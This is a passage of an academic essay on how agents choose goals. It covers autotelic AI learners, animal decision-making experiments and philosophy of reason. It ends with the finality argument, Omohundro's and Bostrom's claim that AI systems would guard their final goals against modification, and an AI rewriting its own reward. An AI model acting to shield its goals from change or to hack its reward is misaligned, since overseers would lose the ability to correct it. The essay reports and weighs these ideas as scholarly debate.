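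The researchers compared five models of how students chose potions. The best model combined a potion's success rate with how far it was from being solved. It received a weight of 0.63 out of 1, compared with 0.12 for a model that used success rate and ordinary learning progress. Students tended to choose potions that they could not yet make but were close to solving, and many kept choosing the same potion until they had solved it. Habit could also explain this repetition, but the result stayed the same when the researchers added a tendency to repeat the last choice to their models.

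Many students also tried recipes in a systematic order, which saves memory because they only have to remember the last recipe they tried. Eight students mostly repeated a few potions they could already make. They succeeded on 67% of their turns when they chose the potion, but on only 46% in the test, where it was chosen for them.

In this game, the fewer untried recipes a potion has, the more likely the next attempt is to solve it. The students could therefore have been attracted by the work they had already done or by their chance of success. *Building momentum* describes experiments that separate these two explanations. People had to keep choosing the same goal until they reached a set target, and sometimes the goal with the most accumulated progress was not the one most likely to succeed. People considered both factors but gave too much weight to accumulated progress.

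The formula for latent progress needs a known, finite number of solutions and clear feedback on each attempt. A novelist, for example, can't count the drafts she has left to rule out. Molinaro and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is specific to the task and that the students chose from a fixed set of goals, whereas people often invent their own. We can therefore learn about evaluation and feasibility from their experiment, but hardly anything about consideration.

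### How an autotelic agent works

An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "goal") generates and selects its own goals and learns by pursuing them. *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) presents a general design that later systems have built on.

In their design, a goal is a formula that scores everything that happens during an attempt. If the goal is to move a ball to position *g*, the score might be

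*f*(τ) = −‖φ(τ) − *g*‖,

where τ is the record of the attempt, φ(τ) is where the ball ended up, and the bars stand for distance. A perfect attempt scores 0, and one that leaves the ball two metres short scores −2. By changing *g*, the agent can generate as many goals for the ball as there are positions. The set of all these goals is a goal space, and each object the agent can perceive may have its own.

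The agent then repeats the following steps:

1. It chooses a goal, favouring goals on which it has been making progress.
2. It attempts the goal with its current method, varied a little, and records what happens.
3. It scores the attempt.
4. It works out an intrinsic reward, such as how much its competence has improved, for having chosen that goal.
5. It uses the score to adjust its method and the intrinsic reward to adjust how it chooses goals.
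6. It stores the attempt, which it can also score against every other goal.

Because of the last step, a failure can still be useful. If the robot tries to push a ball right and the ball goes left, the robot learns something about pushing balls left. Meanwhile, a second process uses the stored attempts to train a policy that can pursue any goal in the space, and it may also revise the goal space.

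Forestier and colleagues tested the design in two simulated worlds and on a real humanoid robot, and included distracting objects that the agent could not control. The agents learned complex skills, such as using one tool to operate another, without a designer setting these skills as targets. Agents that explored many objects learned to control a particular one far more efficiently than agents that practised only with that object. The order of practice that the agents chose worked about as well as one experts had designed by hand.

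### Choosing among thousands of goals

This approach becomes harder with goals in ordinary language, because there are so many of them. Gaven and colleagues built a text-based world called Little-Zoo, in which an agent can pick up objects, grow plants with water and feed animals. It has about 20 million combinations of an instruction and a starting scene, and most are impossible. For example, the agent can't grow a lion if the scene has no water to grow plants. In their sample of 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible and only 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

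Gaven and colleagues gave their agent, a small language model, 500,000 attempts, an average of 20 per goal. That was too few to measure progress on each goal separately, and regularly testing the agent on every goal would have taken too long. Their method, MAGELLAN, uses a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal from the goal's wording. Goals with similar meanings get similar predictions, so what the agent learns from growing one plant also changes the estimates for others. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the predictor's current estimate and one from an earlier version of the predictor. The agent picks some goals completely at random and the rest with probability proportional to their learning progress. The random share falls from 100% to 20% during training, so about 16% of the attempts at the end still go to impossible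 goals.

With MAGELLAN, the agent reached a success rate of at least 90% on every type of possible goal. An agent that tracked progress on each goal separately never mastered growing carnivores. An agent whose designers had sorted the goals into types, with all the impossible ones in one group, learned faster than the MAGELLAN agent. On new goals, MAGELLAN's average error in estimating the agent's success rate was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking and 0.09 for the designers' groups. Gaven and colleagues caution against applying these results to open-ended learning in the real world, because they used small language models and a carefully controlled environment.

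Other recent systems use language models to propose goals. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) describes an agent whose instructions include a step for inventing its next task. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) studies an agent without such an instruction, to see whether it will experiment or play anyway. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) report that five models chose quite differently from people on the potion task. Yet designers who rely on a language model to judge which goals are interesting often assume that its choices resemble a person's.

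None of these methods subtracts a penalty for the resources that learning uses. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes rewarding learning progress minus separately weighted penalties for observation, action, computation and memory. Curiosity would then account for the resources used, as the value of computation does, but Csaky has not yet reported any experiments with this reward. People may instead weigh effort separately from curiosity when deciding what to do. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that they are just as curious when they expect finding out to take more effort.

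### Whether these agents choose their own goals

In MAGELLAN, the designers supplied the 25,000 goals, the test for success at each and the rule for choosing among them. They trained the agent only to maximize its average competence across all the goals. A critic could therefore say that growing a lion is only a subgoal and that the designers chose the one final goal. The same objection applies to many systems described as open-ended. According to *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), agents in this field have no predefined final objective, but designers still specify the set of tasks they might face. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* concedes that an agent's implementation or instructions always constrain its goals, even if the instruction is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

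But people also choose goals by standards they didn't choose. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes human goal-setting as imagining possible futures and picking one that scores well on one's values. People inherit some of these values and acquire others through learning and social norms. If this counts as choosing a goal, then starting with a rule for selecting goals doesn't by itself prevent a machine from choosing its own.

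Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives a more exact account of how an agent with a fixed rule could still set its own goals. He proposes that an agent choose goals by a higher-order objective that depends on its own state. In his main example, the agent prefers goals that will turn out better than it currently expects:

U(*g*) = V(*g*) − V̂(*g*),

where V(*g*) is how well the agent would really do at the goal and V̂(*g*) is its current estimate. If it expects 0.3 and could achieve 0.8, the goal scores 0.5. A goal that it has mastered scores 0 because there is no surprise left, and so does a goal that it correctly believes to be impossible. Two robots that follow this rule will choose different goals if they have had different experiences.

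Under Gershman's rule, an agent that can choose its own rewards would gain nothing by making every situation maximally rewarding, because it would come to expect the high reward and would no longer be surprised by it. A practical difficulty is that the agent doesn't know V(*g*). If it did, it would already have corrected its estimate. It has to predict which goals will pleasantly surprise it, and recent learning progress is one basis for that prediction.

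Gershman points out that anyone can redescribe a two-level agent like this as an ordinary agent with one fixed reward, by counting its internal state as part of its environment. A critic can therefore always say that the agent has a single goal, and can say the same of the photographer if her feelings follow a fixed rule. We can't tell from the mathematics whether either of them chooses their own goals, so it is more useful to ask how much of the selection process an agent's own activity can change.

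Forestier and colleagues gave their agents fixed tools for constructing goals but noted that agents could in principle learn such tools. Language models can already write goals that nobody listed in advance. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes systems that improve both the new things they produce and the mechanisms that produce them. Such a system could change how it selects goals, though it would still need some standard for deciding which changes are improvements.

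Learning progress is also a narrow standard, because it measures whether an agent is getting better at something but not whether the skill is worth having. A robot that kept improving at balancing stones would go on doing it while the apples rotted. The photographer could give up portraits because they made her miserable, even if her pictures were getting better every week. A pianist may play a piece for years after she has mastered it, but an agent that followed only learning progress would move on, since its goals are more like exercises than final ends.

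Gershman adds a share of V(*g*) to the score so that an agent keeps some interest in goals it has mastered. If that share is 20%, a mastered goal worth 1 still scores 0.2. Designers could add other signals, as people seem to use several, but they would then have to choose a weight for each.

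## Whether animals reason under limits and choose goals

Natural selection has already set the weights for the signals that guide a rat or a starling, so nobody has to choose them. Animals also have to find food, shelter and mates with little time and information. Biologists have therefore used animals to test many ideas about limited reasoners.

The results are easy to misread. Hardly anyone disputes that animals have limits, but that does not show that their ways of deciding suit those limits. Even if their methods suit their limits, it does not follow that animals reason about how to get what they want, or about what to want.

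### What rationality means for an animal

The Oxford biologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished three uses of the word "rational" in *Meanings of Rationality* (2006). Philosophers and psychologists usually call a belief or action rational if the agent arrived at it by reasoning. Economists call choices rational if they are consistent enough to count as maximising some utility function, whatever process produced them. Biologists can call behaviour rational if it maximises fitness in the kind of environment where the species evolved.

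Each sense of "rational" needs its own evidence. To check for consistency, a researcher offers the same options in several combinations and sees whether the animal's ranking changes. To check for biological rationality, she measures what the behaviour achieves, such as food per minute or surviving young, and compares it with what the animal could have achieved by behaving differently. To find out whether the animal reasoned, which neither test shows, she has to change something that would matter only to an animal acting for a particular reason.

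Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, endorse the conclusion of Kacelnik and his colleagues that economists' axioms of consistent choice are neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. A starling that always preferred less food to more would be consistent but would soon starve. An animal may also do well to sample a poor source of food now and then in case it has improved, even if this makes its choices look inconsistent. Icard describes a "thin" conception of rationality that requires only that an agent act in the way that best brings about what is good for it. It applies to animals without any assumption about what goes on in their heads, so an animal can meet it without thinking.

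### Ants, bees and mice

When its nest breaks, a colony of the rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* sends scouts to find another. A scout that likes a site leads others there, and once enough ants are inside at the same time, the scouts start carrying the rest of the colony to it. In *Speed versus accuracy in collective decision making* (2003), Nigel Franks and colleagues compared colonies in calm conditions with colonies in harsh ones, where remaining without a nest was more dangerous. In harsh conditions the colonies moved sooner, chose worse nests more often and required fewer ants at a site before moving. The colonies had found all the sites before they began to move, so their mistakes came from hasty judgement rather than a lack of options.

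A simplified calculation shows why the size of this quorum matters. Suppose each scout independently stays in a good nest 60% of the time and in a poor one 30% of the time. Both scouts in a group of two would stay in a good nest 36% of the time and in a poor one 9% of the time, so a good nest is four times as likely to pass. With groups of five, a good nest is 32 times as likely to pass, but all five scouts would stay in it less than 8% of the time. The colony would then have to wait for about thirteen groups on average instead of three, which is too long if it is exposed to the wind.

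Individual bumblebees make a similar trade-off. Lars Chittka and colleagues (2003) trained bees to tell apart artificial flowers of very similar colours. When a wrong choice brought bitter quinine instead of plain water, the bees took longer over each choice and made fewer mistakes.

Grujic, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Rational inattention in mice*, studied how animals divide their attention. Seven mice looked at two striped patterns on a screen and had to turn a wheel to move the more vertical one to the middle. A correct choice earned milkshake and a wrong one earned nothing. Near-horizontal stripes always appeared more often than near-vertical ones, but the rewards varied. In one set of sessions, every correct choice earned the same amount; in a second, more vertical stripes earned more; and in a third, more horizontal stripes earned more. Each mouse spent between 20 and 50 sessions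 under each arrangement and could learn which one applied only from the milkshake it received.

The researchers assumed a penalty for seeing precisely, and calculated how a mouse should distribute its precision to get the most milkshake after subtracting that penalty. If the penalty is small and perception is nearly free of noise, the mouse should look most carefully at the stripes it sees most often. With as much noise as the mice had, however, it should see stripes nearer the vertical more precisely, even though they were rarer. It should also shift precision towards whichever stripes earned more milkshake.

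The mice did both. In simulations by Grujic and colleagues, an agent that used the wrong distribution for its circumstances lost roughly 10 to 20% of its reward. The model explained the mice's choices better than a purely descriptive one with the same number of parameters. The researchers also fitted a version that could distribute precision in any way, which produced much the same pattern. This makes it less likely that they found an efficient distribution only because they had built one into their model.

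The experiment used only seven mice, and the researchers estimated how much effort precision takes from the mice's choices instead of measuring the energy their brains used. The results are good evidence that mice adapt their attention to the rewards available, but weaker evidence that they strike the best balance between milkshake and effort.

A mouse could reach nearly the best distribution of attention by trial and error, so the study doesn't show that it works out where to look. The researchers built a second model that adjusts attention a little after each trial, depending on the reward and on confidence in the choice. This model explained the choices about as well as the one that calculates the best distribution in advance.

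### A decision without a brain

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is not an animal, but it clearly shows the gap between a well-fitted rule and reasoning. It has no neurons and spends much of its life as a single cell with millions of nuclei, spreading over the forest floor in a network of veins. *Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) reviews what it can do. It chooses the richer of two foods. When it chooses among three, the faster it decides, the less likely it is to pick the best one, much as with the ants. It also avoids its own slime trail unless it detects food there, which gets it out of dead ends.

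Slime moulds also balance their diet. Researchers grew them on 35 mixtures of protein and carbohydrate and found that they did best with twice as much protein as carbohydrate. When the researchers then offered them eleven foods at once, none adequate alone, the slime moulds spread over different foods in the proportions that made up the best diet. Simon's organism kept a separate store for each need, and a slime mould seems to do something similar without a nervous system.

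Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested whether slime moulds make a mistake familiar from studies of shoppers, which is to change their preference between two options when a worse one is added. Bright light damages slime moulds, so food in the light has a drawback. According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the slime moulds chose about equally often between a food with 3% oatmeal in the dark and one with 5% oatmeal in the light. The researchers then added a food with 1% oatmeal in the dark. Hardly any slime moulds chose it, but about 80% now chose the 3% food and about 20% the 5% food. Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes the effect in starved slime moulds.

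By the economists' standard this is irrational, because an unwanted option should not affect the choice between the other two. A very simple rule would produce it. Suppose an organism compares every pair of foods on richness and darkness, and scores each food by its wins minus its losses. With only the 3% and 5% foods, each wins once and loses once, so both score zero. When the 1% food is added, the 3% food beats it on richness and ties with it on darkness, gaining one point. The 5% food beats it on richness but loses on darkness, so its score stays at zero and the 3% food is ahead.

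The slime mould can choose between foods without counting anything. Parts of the cell contract rhythmically, faster when they touch something attractive and more slowly near something harmful, and each part influences its neighbours. Veins that carry more fluid grow thicker and then carry still more. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) attribute the slime mould's inconsistent choices to this feedback. Once one vein is well established, a vein to a better food has trouble growing as thick, and early chance differences matter more when there are more foods to reach.

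This inconsistency probably did little harm to a slime mould that picked one of the two main foods 80% of the time instead of 50%, because the two were about equally attractive to begin with. The rule would look badly fitted only if a decoy drew the slime mould to a clearly worse food. Slime moulds can also send branches to several foods, so in the wild they seldom have to choose only one.

Beekman and Latty cite work in which individual ants change their preferences when researchers add a decoy, but Nicolis and colleagues report that whole colonies of house-hunting ants are sometimes unaffected. This may be because a scout that visits only one site can't compare it with a decoy it has never seen, so the colony combines many separate judgements. A group can therefore be more consistent than any of its members, even if none of them notices the inconsistency.

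*Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould research, defines a decision as selecting an option based on features the organism can perceive. Slime moulds make decisions in this sense, but the review adds that they could make most of them simply by moving towards some stimuli and away from others. Their behaviour can be adaptive, and even ingenious, without their acting for reasons.

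### Inconsistent choices that may be sensible

Some apparent failures of rationality in animals may result from how the experiments are designed. A researcher can tell a person what three options are worth, but an animal has to learn this by trying each one many times. If one option gives little food, animals trained with it end up hungrier than animals trained without it, and hunger can affect what they prefer.

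Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, studied how European starlings choose between options. Adding a poor option changed which of the better options the birds preferred, as in earlier studies that had concluded that animals were irrational. But the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the difference in the birds' state between conditions. A hungry starling and a well-fed one can choose differently and both be consistent.

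The explanation is harder to apply to slime moulds. They needed no training on the 1% food before they chose, so the decoy is less likely to have altered their hunger beforehand.

An unwanted option can also properly influence an animal's choice by indicating what the animal will find soon. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that maximises its rate of food gain may therefore violate economists' axioms of rational choice.

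For example, suppose a bird can eat a small berry, worth 2 units of energy, in 2 seconds, or open and eat a nut, worth 6 units, in 10 seconds. The bird can't look for other food while it eats, so the energy it could have found in that time must be subtracted. If the surroundings usually yield 0.3 units a second, the berry is worth 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and the nut 6 − 3 = 3, so the bird should take the nut. Now suppose the bird also sees a tough seed, which is worth only 1 unit and takes 5 seconds to eat, and that such seeds are found only where food is plentiful and the surroundings yield 0.6 units a second. The berry is then worth 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 and the nut 6 − 6 = 0, so the bird should take the berry. The bird should never eat the seed, but it is right to take the seed into account, because its presence shows that food is plentiful.

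An economist could restore consistency by describing the options more fully, so that "a nut in a rich place" and "a nut in a poor place" are different options. But it is hard to say in advance which differences count, and without such a rule any set of choices could be described as consistent.

### How a rat's goals change

None of these experiments shows that an animal represents a goal and acts to reach it. The mice might have learned to turn the wheel one way when they saw certain stripes without expecting milkshake. To test whether an animal acts because it expects and wants a particular outcome, psychologists change the outcome's value when the animal cannot connect the change with the action.

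Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) taught rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. Then, away from the lever, they let the rats eat one of the foods and injected them with lithium chloride to make them ill, repeating this until the rats no longer wanted that food. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer produced food. Rats that had been made ill after eating the lever's food pressed less than rats that had been made ill after eating the free food.

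Because the lever delivered no food during the test, the rat could not discover then that pressing now produced something nasty. A rat that had only acquired a tendency to press would have had no reason to change, because it had never been ill after pressing. To press less, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that the lever brings this food and that this food is bad. That is a simple form of reasoning about means, or at least produces the same behaviour.

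Practice can remove this flexibility by turning an action into a habit. In later experiments, Adams (1982) found that rats that had earned food by pressing a lever 100 times pressed less after the food lost its value, while rats that had done so 500 times kept pressing.

In a 1991 experiment on how goals get their value, Bernard Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill once, shortly after a session of pressing for a reward. When the rats could press again, they pressed as much as ever unless they had tasted the reward in the meantime. The illness had made the food unpleasant, but the rats behaved as though they didn't know this until they tasted it. Adams and Dickinson's rats had been able to find this out over several meals.

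Changes in hunger can also change an outcome's value as a goal, but only after the animal has experienced the outcome in the new state. Balleine (1992) trained rats to press a lever for food when they were not hungry. When he tested them hungry, with no food coming from the lever, they pressed more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry. Rats trained while hungry kept working for the food when they were full, unless they had already eaten it while full and learned how little they enjoyed it. Balleine and Dickinson called this process incentive learning.

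One could write the value that guides the action as V(food, state), with a separate entry for each state. The rat fills in the entry for "hungry" by eating the food while hungry, not merely by becoming hungry. It can then use that entry whenever it is hungry again.

Balleine, Garner and Dickinson (1995) used illness to make two rewards unpleasant to rats, then let the rats taste one while on an anti-nausea drug and the other without it. Later, with neither reward available, the rats worked harder for the one they had tasted with the drug. They seem to have learned what each reward was worth from how they felt when they tasted it.

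These experiments are the closest laboratory parallel to Simon's example of tasting cheese. Like Millgram's photographer, the rat drops a goal because of how it felt. But every rat that is ill after a meal judges the food by the same standard, and nothing in the experiments suggests that a rat could revise that standard.

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) repeatedly showed rats a lever just before squirting disgustingly strong salt water into their mouths, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. When the researchers then severely depleted the salt in the rats' bodies, the rats immediately approached and nibbled the lever, although they had never tasted salt in that state. A built-in appetite can apparently change how attractive a cue is immediately, whereas the value of an outcome that an animal works for usually changes only after the animal experiences that outcome in its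 new state.

Values learned in one state may also persist in another. Barnaby Marsh, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004) trained starlings to get food from one source when hungry and from another when they had recently eaten. Both sources gave the same food after the same delay. The birds later preferred the source they had used when hungry, whether or not they were hungry when they chose. They seem to have remembered how much the food had improved their condition rather than how much food there was. This could be a useful shortcut for a bird with little memory, but it can lead to a worse choice if the source it used when hungry is slower.

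Western scrub-jays seem able to prepare for a need they don't currently have. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007), in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, put jays in one compartment on some mornings, where they got breakfast, and in another on other mornings, where they got none. One evening the jays unexpectedly received pine nuts that they could hide in either compartment, and they hid far more in the one without breakfast. In a second experiment, each compartment provided a different breakfast food, and the jays tended to hide each food in the compartment that didn't provide it.

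The jays chose a means well before they needed it. But storing food is an instinctive drive in this species, and the experiment gave them no chance to choose a different goal. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of flexible subgoals than of reasoning about final goals.

### How chimpanzees use evidence

A chimpanzee that picks the cup with food in it may have known where the food was or may have guessed. To distinguish the two, Jones and Call (2024), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*, let chimpanzees choose one of two cups and then exchange it, if they wanted, for a smaller reward that was certain. If the certain reward is worth 0.6 of the hidden one, a chimpanzee that saw the food go into its cup should refuse the exchange, but one that guessed should accept, because it has only an even chance of being right.

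The chimpanzees accepted the exchange more often when they had not seen where the food went. In further experiments they learned what was in the cup they had not chosen, and they changed their behaviour accordingly. If the other cup is empty, a chimpanzee's own cup must contain the food, so the exchange is no longer worth making. Jones and Call conclude that an animal doesn't need language to draw an inference of the form "A or B, not A, therefore B".

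An animal might draw such inferences without considering why it believes anything. *Nonverbal Rationality?* (2025) calls this unreflective belief revision. For example, a person who thinks there are apples in the cupboard changes her mind when she looks again and sees none. She doesn't need to compare her evidence, because what she sees replaces the old belief.

Responding properly to the loss of evidence for a belief is harder than responding to proof that the belief is false. Suppose someone believes there are apples in a cupboard because she saw them, then learns that the ones she saw were wax. There could still be real apples behind them, but she has lost her reason for thinking so. *Nonverbal Rationality?* tested two-year-old children, dogs and pigs and found that their responses to unreliability were unselective, though to different degrees. An animal that becomes wary of everything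 after one misleading cue hasn't shown that it knows which of its beliefs depended on that cue.

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, published by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, provides the strongest evidence so far. The researchers hid food in one of two boxes and gave chimpanzees evidence about its location. Some evidence was strong, such as seeing the food, and some was weak, such as hearing a rattle when the experimenter shook the box. After a chimpanzee chose a box, it received evidence for the other one and could choose again. Chimpanzees usually switched if the new evidence was stronger and kept their first choice if it was weaker. In the last of five experiments, the researchers undermined earlier evidence, for example by revealing that a stone had made the rattle, and the chimpanzees took this into account when they chose again.

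The last experiment is the most telling, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose a rattle makes it three times as likely that the food is in box A as in box B, so the probability of A is 75%. A glimpse of food in B then multiplies the odds of B by 19, which makes the odds 3 to 19 and lowers the probability of A to about 14%. A chimpanzee could get this far by keeping only a running estimate for A. But if the glimpse turns out to have been of a picture of food, the estimate should return to 75%, which the chimpanzee can't work out from 14% alone. It also has to remember how much the glimpse changed the odds.

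Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees represent evidence and weigh it in a reflective process. The experiments support the claim that chimpanzees track where a belief came from. It is less certain that they reflect, since a simple program could store each cue with a weight and delete the cue when something discredited it, without understanding what makes a cue a good reason. The study also tested only their beliefs about where the food was. They wanted food throughout and had no reason to question that goal.

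### Hume, Korsgaard and Hurley

David Hume thought it obvious that animals "are endow'd with thought and reason as well as men". In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he observed that a dog avoids fire and precipices, and treats its master differently from a stranger, because it has learned from experience what to expect. In Hume's view, people and dogs both form such expectations by habit rather than argument, since nobody can prove that fire will go on burning. He proposed that any theory of how people think should also explain what animals do in the same circumstances.

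The behaviour of Adams and Dickinson's rats fits this account well. Hume thought that people reason better than animals, but the differences he listed in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), in attention, memory and the ability to follow a long chain of consequences, are all differences of degree. A theory of limited reasoners could adopt his list almost unchanged.

Hume's standard for reason may be too easy to meet. Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues gave slime moulds three ten-minute spells of cold, dry air at regular intervals. The slime moulds then slowed down when the next spell was due, although none came. Beekman and Latty describe a possible mechanism in which changes of pressure open new channels in the cell's interior, which take time to close. If learning what follows what is enough for reason, it is hard to deny that a cell working this way reasons. Hume could answer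 that the slime mould has no lively idea of the coming cold, but then we would need evidence about its ideas as well as its behaviour.

Unlike Hume, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard thinks the difference between human and animal reasoning is more than one of degree. In *Self-Constitution* (2009) and *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that an animal's instincts serve as its principles. They make certain things appear to it as food to eat or dangers to flee, and it acts accordingly. She accepts that animals act and learn, and that some are highly intelligent. But she distinguishes intelligence, the ability to understand how the world works, from reason, the ability to examine the grounds of one's own beliefs and actions. A person who wants to run away can notice that she is afraid and ask whether her fear is a good reason to run. Korsgaard thinks other animals can't do this, so they can't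 assess the principles on which they act.

In *Animal Action in the Space of Reasons* (2003), Susan Hurley argued for a position between reflex and full reflection, in which an animal may have its own reasons for what it does but can use them only in some contexts, which she called islands of practical rationality. A person who sees that a bird in the hand can be worth two in the bush can apply the idea to money or friendship, but an animal might be able to choose suitable means to an end only when dealing with rivals, and not when looking for food.

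One of her examples is Sheba, a chimpanzee in experiments by Sarah Boysen and colleagues. Sheba saw two dishes of sweets. The dish she pointed to went to another chimpanzee and she got the other, so she had to point to the smaller amount to get the larger one. She kept pointing to the larger amount. When the researchers replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned to read, she pointed to the smaller number. When they brought back real sweets, she pointed to the larger amount again.

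So Sheba could find the right means to her end, but only when the sight of food didn't interfere. Hurley's view describes her better than simply saying that she does or does not reason. It also fits the rats, whose pressing was sensitive to its results after 100 rewards but not after 500. The weakness of this view is that if every failure is attributed to context, no failure counts against the claim that the animal has reasons. Hurley's account is most informative when someone can predict beforehand where the animal will fail, as one now could for Sheba with any visible food.

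Much of the evidence is consistent with the line Korsgaard draws. The ants, bees and mice do well without assessing anything, and she never denied that rats or jays could learn to use means. But the experiments make "instinctive principle" a rather incomplete description. Rats have no instinct to press levers, and they can stop pressing when the food turns bad. A drive such as hunger is still instinctive, as are the feelings that set the value of each outcome. Craig's theory of instinct already allowed for this. Korsgaard's claim fits Millgram's migrating birds much better than it fits a rat that has to taste its food to find out whether it still wants it.

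Evidence from chimpanzees challenges the distinction itself more directly. Korsgaard counts the ability to assess the grounds of one's beliefs as part of reason, and an animal that drops a belief based on a noise because a stone made the noise is at least responding to the quality of its grounds. If Schleihauf and colleagues are right about how it does so, some animals can step back from a belief. A defender could reply that the chimpanzee is thinking about a box and a stone, not about its own mind. That may be true, but people often assess their evidence in the same way. When a detective discovers that a witness was out of town, for example, she thinks about the witness rather than her own beliefs.

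The line between humans and other animals has held up better for goals so far. The experiments described here change what an outcome is worth to an animal or how the animal can obtain it, and the animal adjusts. They don't show an animal treating its own hunger, fear or disgust as possibly misleading. The lack of such evidence in rats and jays doesn't prove that no animal could do this, since Korsgaard's claim is about what animals are capable of and the tests were designed for other purposes.

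Researchers could adapt the chimpanzee study by giving an animal a bad experience with a food, revealing that the food had not caused it, and seeing whether the animal went back to working for the food. People don't find this easy. The psychologist Martin Seligman fell ill after eating steak with béarnaise sauce and found the sauce disgusting afterwards, even though he had learned that the cause was almost certainly a stomach virus. He could still judge that his disgust was no evidence against the sauce, and eat it to please a host. Rats have a distantly related ability. They develop a weaker dislike of a new taste when it comes with another taste that already predicts illness. But this limits what they learn in the first place, and ordinary theories of association can explain it without supposing that the rat ever questions its disgust.

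## Whether an artificial agent can revise its final goals

A machine might be able to read and rewrite its final goal, because that goal may be a few lines of code, whereas a rat can't inspect or change the source of its disgust. Several researchers have argued that a machine would hardly ever have a good reason to change its goal.

### Two senses of autonomy

Engineers usually call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance. A self-driving car decides when to brake and which lane to take, but its designers decided beforehand that it should drive safely and efficiently, and its passenger chooses the destination. Philosophers usually reserve the word for an agent that decides for itself what to pursue, which Kant described as giving oneself the law. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) calls this full autonomy.

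An agent can work unsupervised without being able to choose or question its goals, and the reverse is also possible. An orchard robot could work alone all summer towards a goal it can't question, while a nurse whose supervisor checks every dose may have chosen nursing after years of thought.

Autonomy may also come in degrees. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler describes the philosopher Margaret Boden's view that a machine is more autonomous the more its own experience shapes the mechanisms behind its behaviour, the more these mechanisms emerge from its own activity, and the more it can reflect on them and change them. Wheeler adds that a fully autonomous agent must be able to arrive at its own plan of life and revise it in the light of experience. A robot that has learned where apples fall has some autonomy in Boden's sense, but it may still be unable to assess whether apples are worth collecting.

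### The finality argument

Totschnig's name for the case against full autonomy in machines is the finality argument. It runs as follows:

1. A rational agent has a final goal and judges every action by how well it serves that goal.
2. Changing the goal is itself an action, so the agent judges the change by the goal it has now.
3. An agent that gives up a goal will usually do less to achieve it.
4. Changing the goal would therefore usually serve the present goal badly.
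5. So a rational agent will usually keep its final goal.

Suppose the orchard robot can swap its goal of collecting apples for one of drawing maps. Over 100 days it would collect 1,500 apples if it kept its goal and 200 if it changed, so it refuses. The satisfaction it would later get from its maps doesn't count in favour of changing, because the robot decides while it still cares only about apples. In symbols, it compares E[u(*h*) | keep] with E[u(*h*) | change], where *h* is the history that follows and u is its present utility function in both cases.

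The finality argument depends on a machine being designed to judge changes to its goals by the goals it has now. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues imagine a brain implant that produces permanent ecstasy but still lets its owner look after her physical needs. A person who judges the implant by her current goals will refuse it because she would stop pursuing them, while a person who wants the largest total of future reward will accept. A learning machine that maximises future reward, whatever produces it, might rewrite its own reward for the same reason.

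Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it. Bostrom (2012) calls it goal-content integrity in *The Superintelligent Will* and limits it to final goals, since an intelligent agent will change its subgoals whenever it learns something relevant. He thinks preserving its final goals may matter more to a software agent than survival does, because an exact copy can pursue the same goals in its place.

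Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent would have reason to change a final goal. A neighbour might offer to prune the robot's trees, which would yield 300 more apples, in return for 10 apples afterwards. If he can inspect the robot's code and will trust it only if it values keeping promises for its own sake, the robot should add that goal. An agent may also have preferences about what it values. Someone who decides to have a child may not like children yet, but may want to become a person who does. Like Schmidtz's surgeon, she acquires a new final goal because of something she already wants.

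These cases fit the argument's reasoning, which is much the same as that of instrumentalism about people, because each change serves a goal the agent already has. A critic could object that people sometimes abandon a political cause to devote themselves to their families, or the other way round. According to Totschnig, defenders reply that such people never had a well-defined final goal, only a jumble of instincts and social influences. That may be true of many people, but then the argument applies only to machines whose designers have avoided such a jumble.

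### The orthogonality thesis

The finality argument doesn't limit which goal a machine starts with. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine might want only to count grains of sand. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action would support the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it, since a strong enough desire could outweigh any motivation that came from beliefs. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence* because he thinks the thesis is false if taken literally. A machine that wanted to be less efficient would not stay intelligent for long, and one that took twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly function. Armstrong's version concerns only which agents could exist,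 so it could be true even if every intelligent machine eventually revised its goals.

### How learning can change a goal

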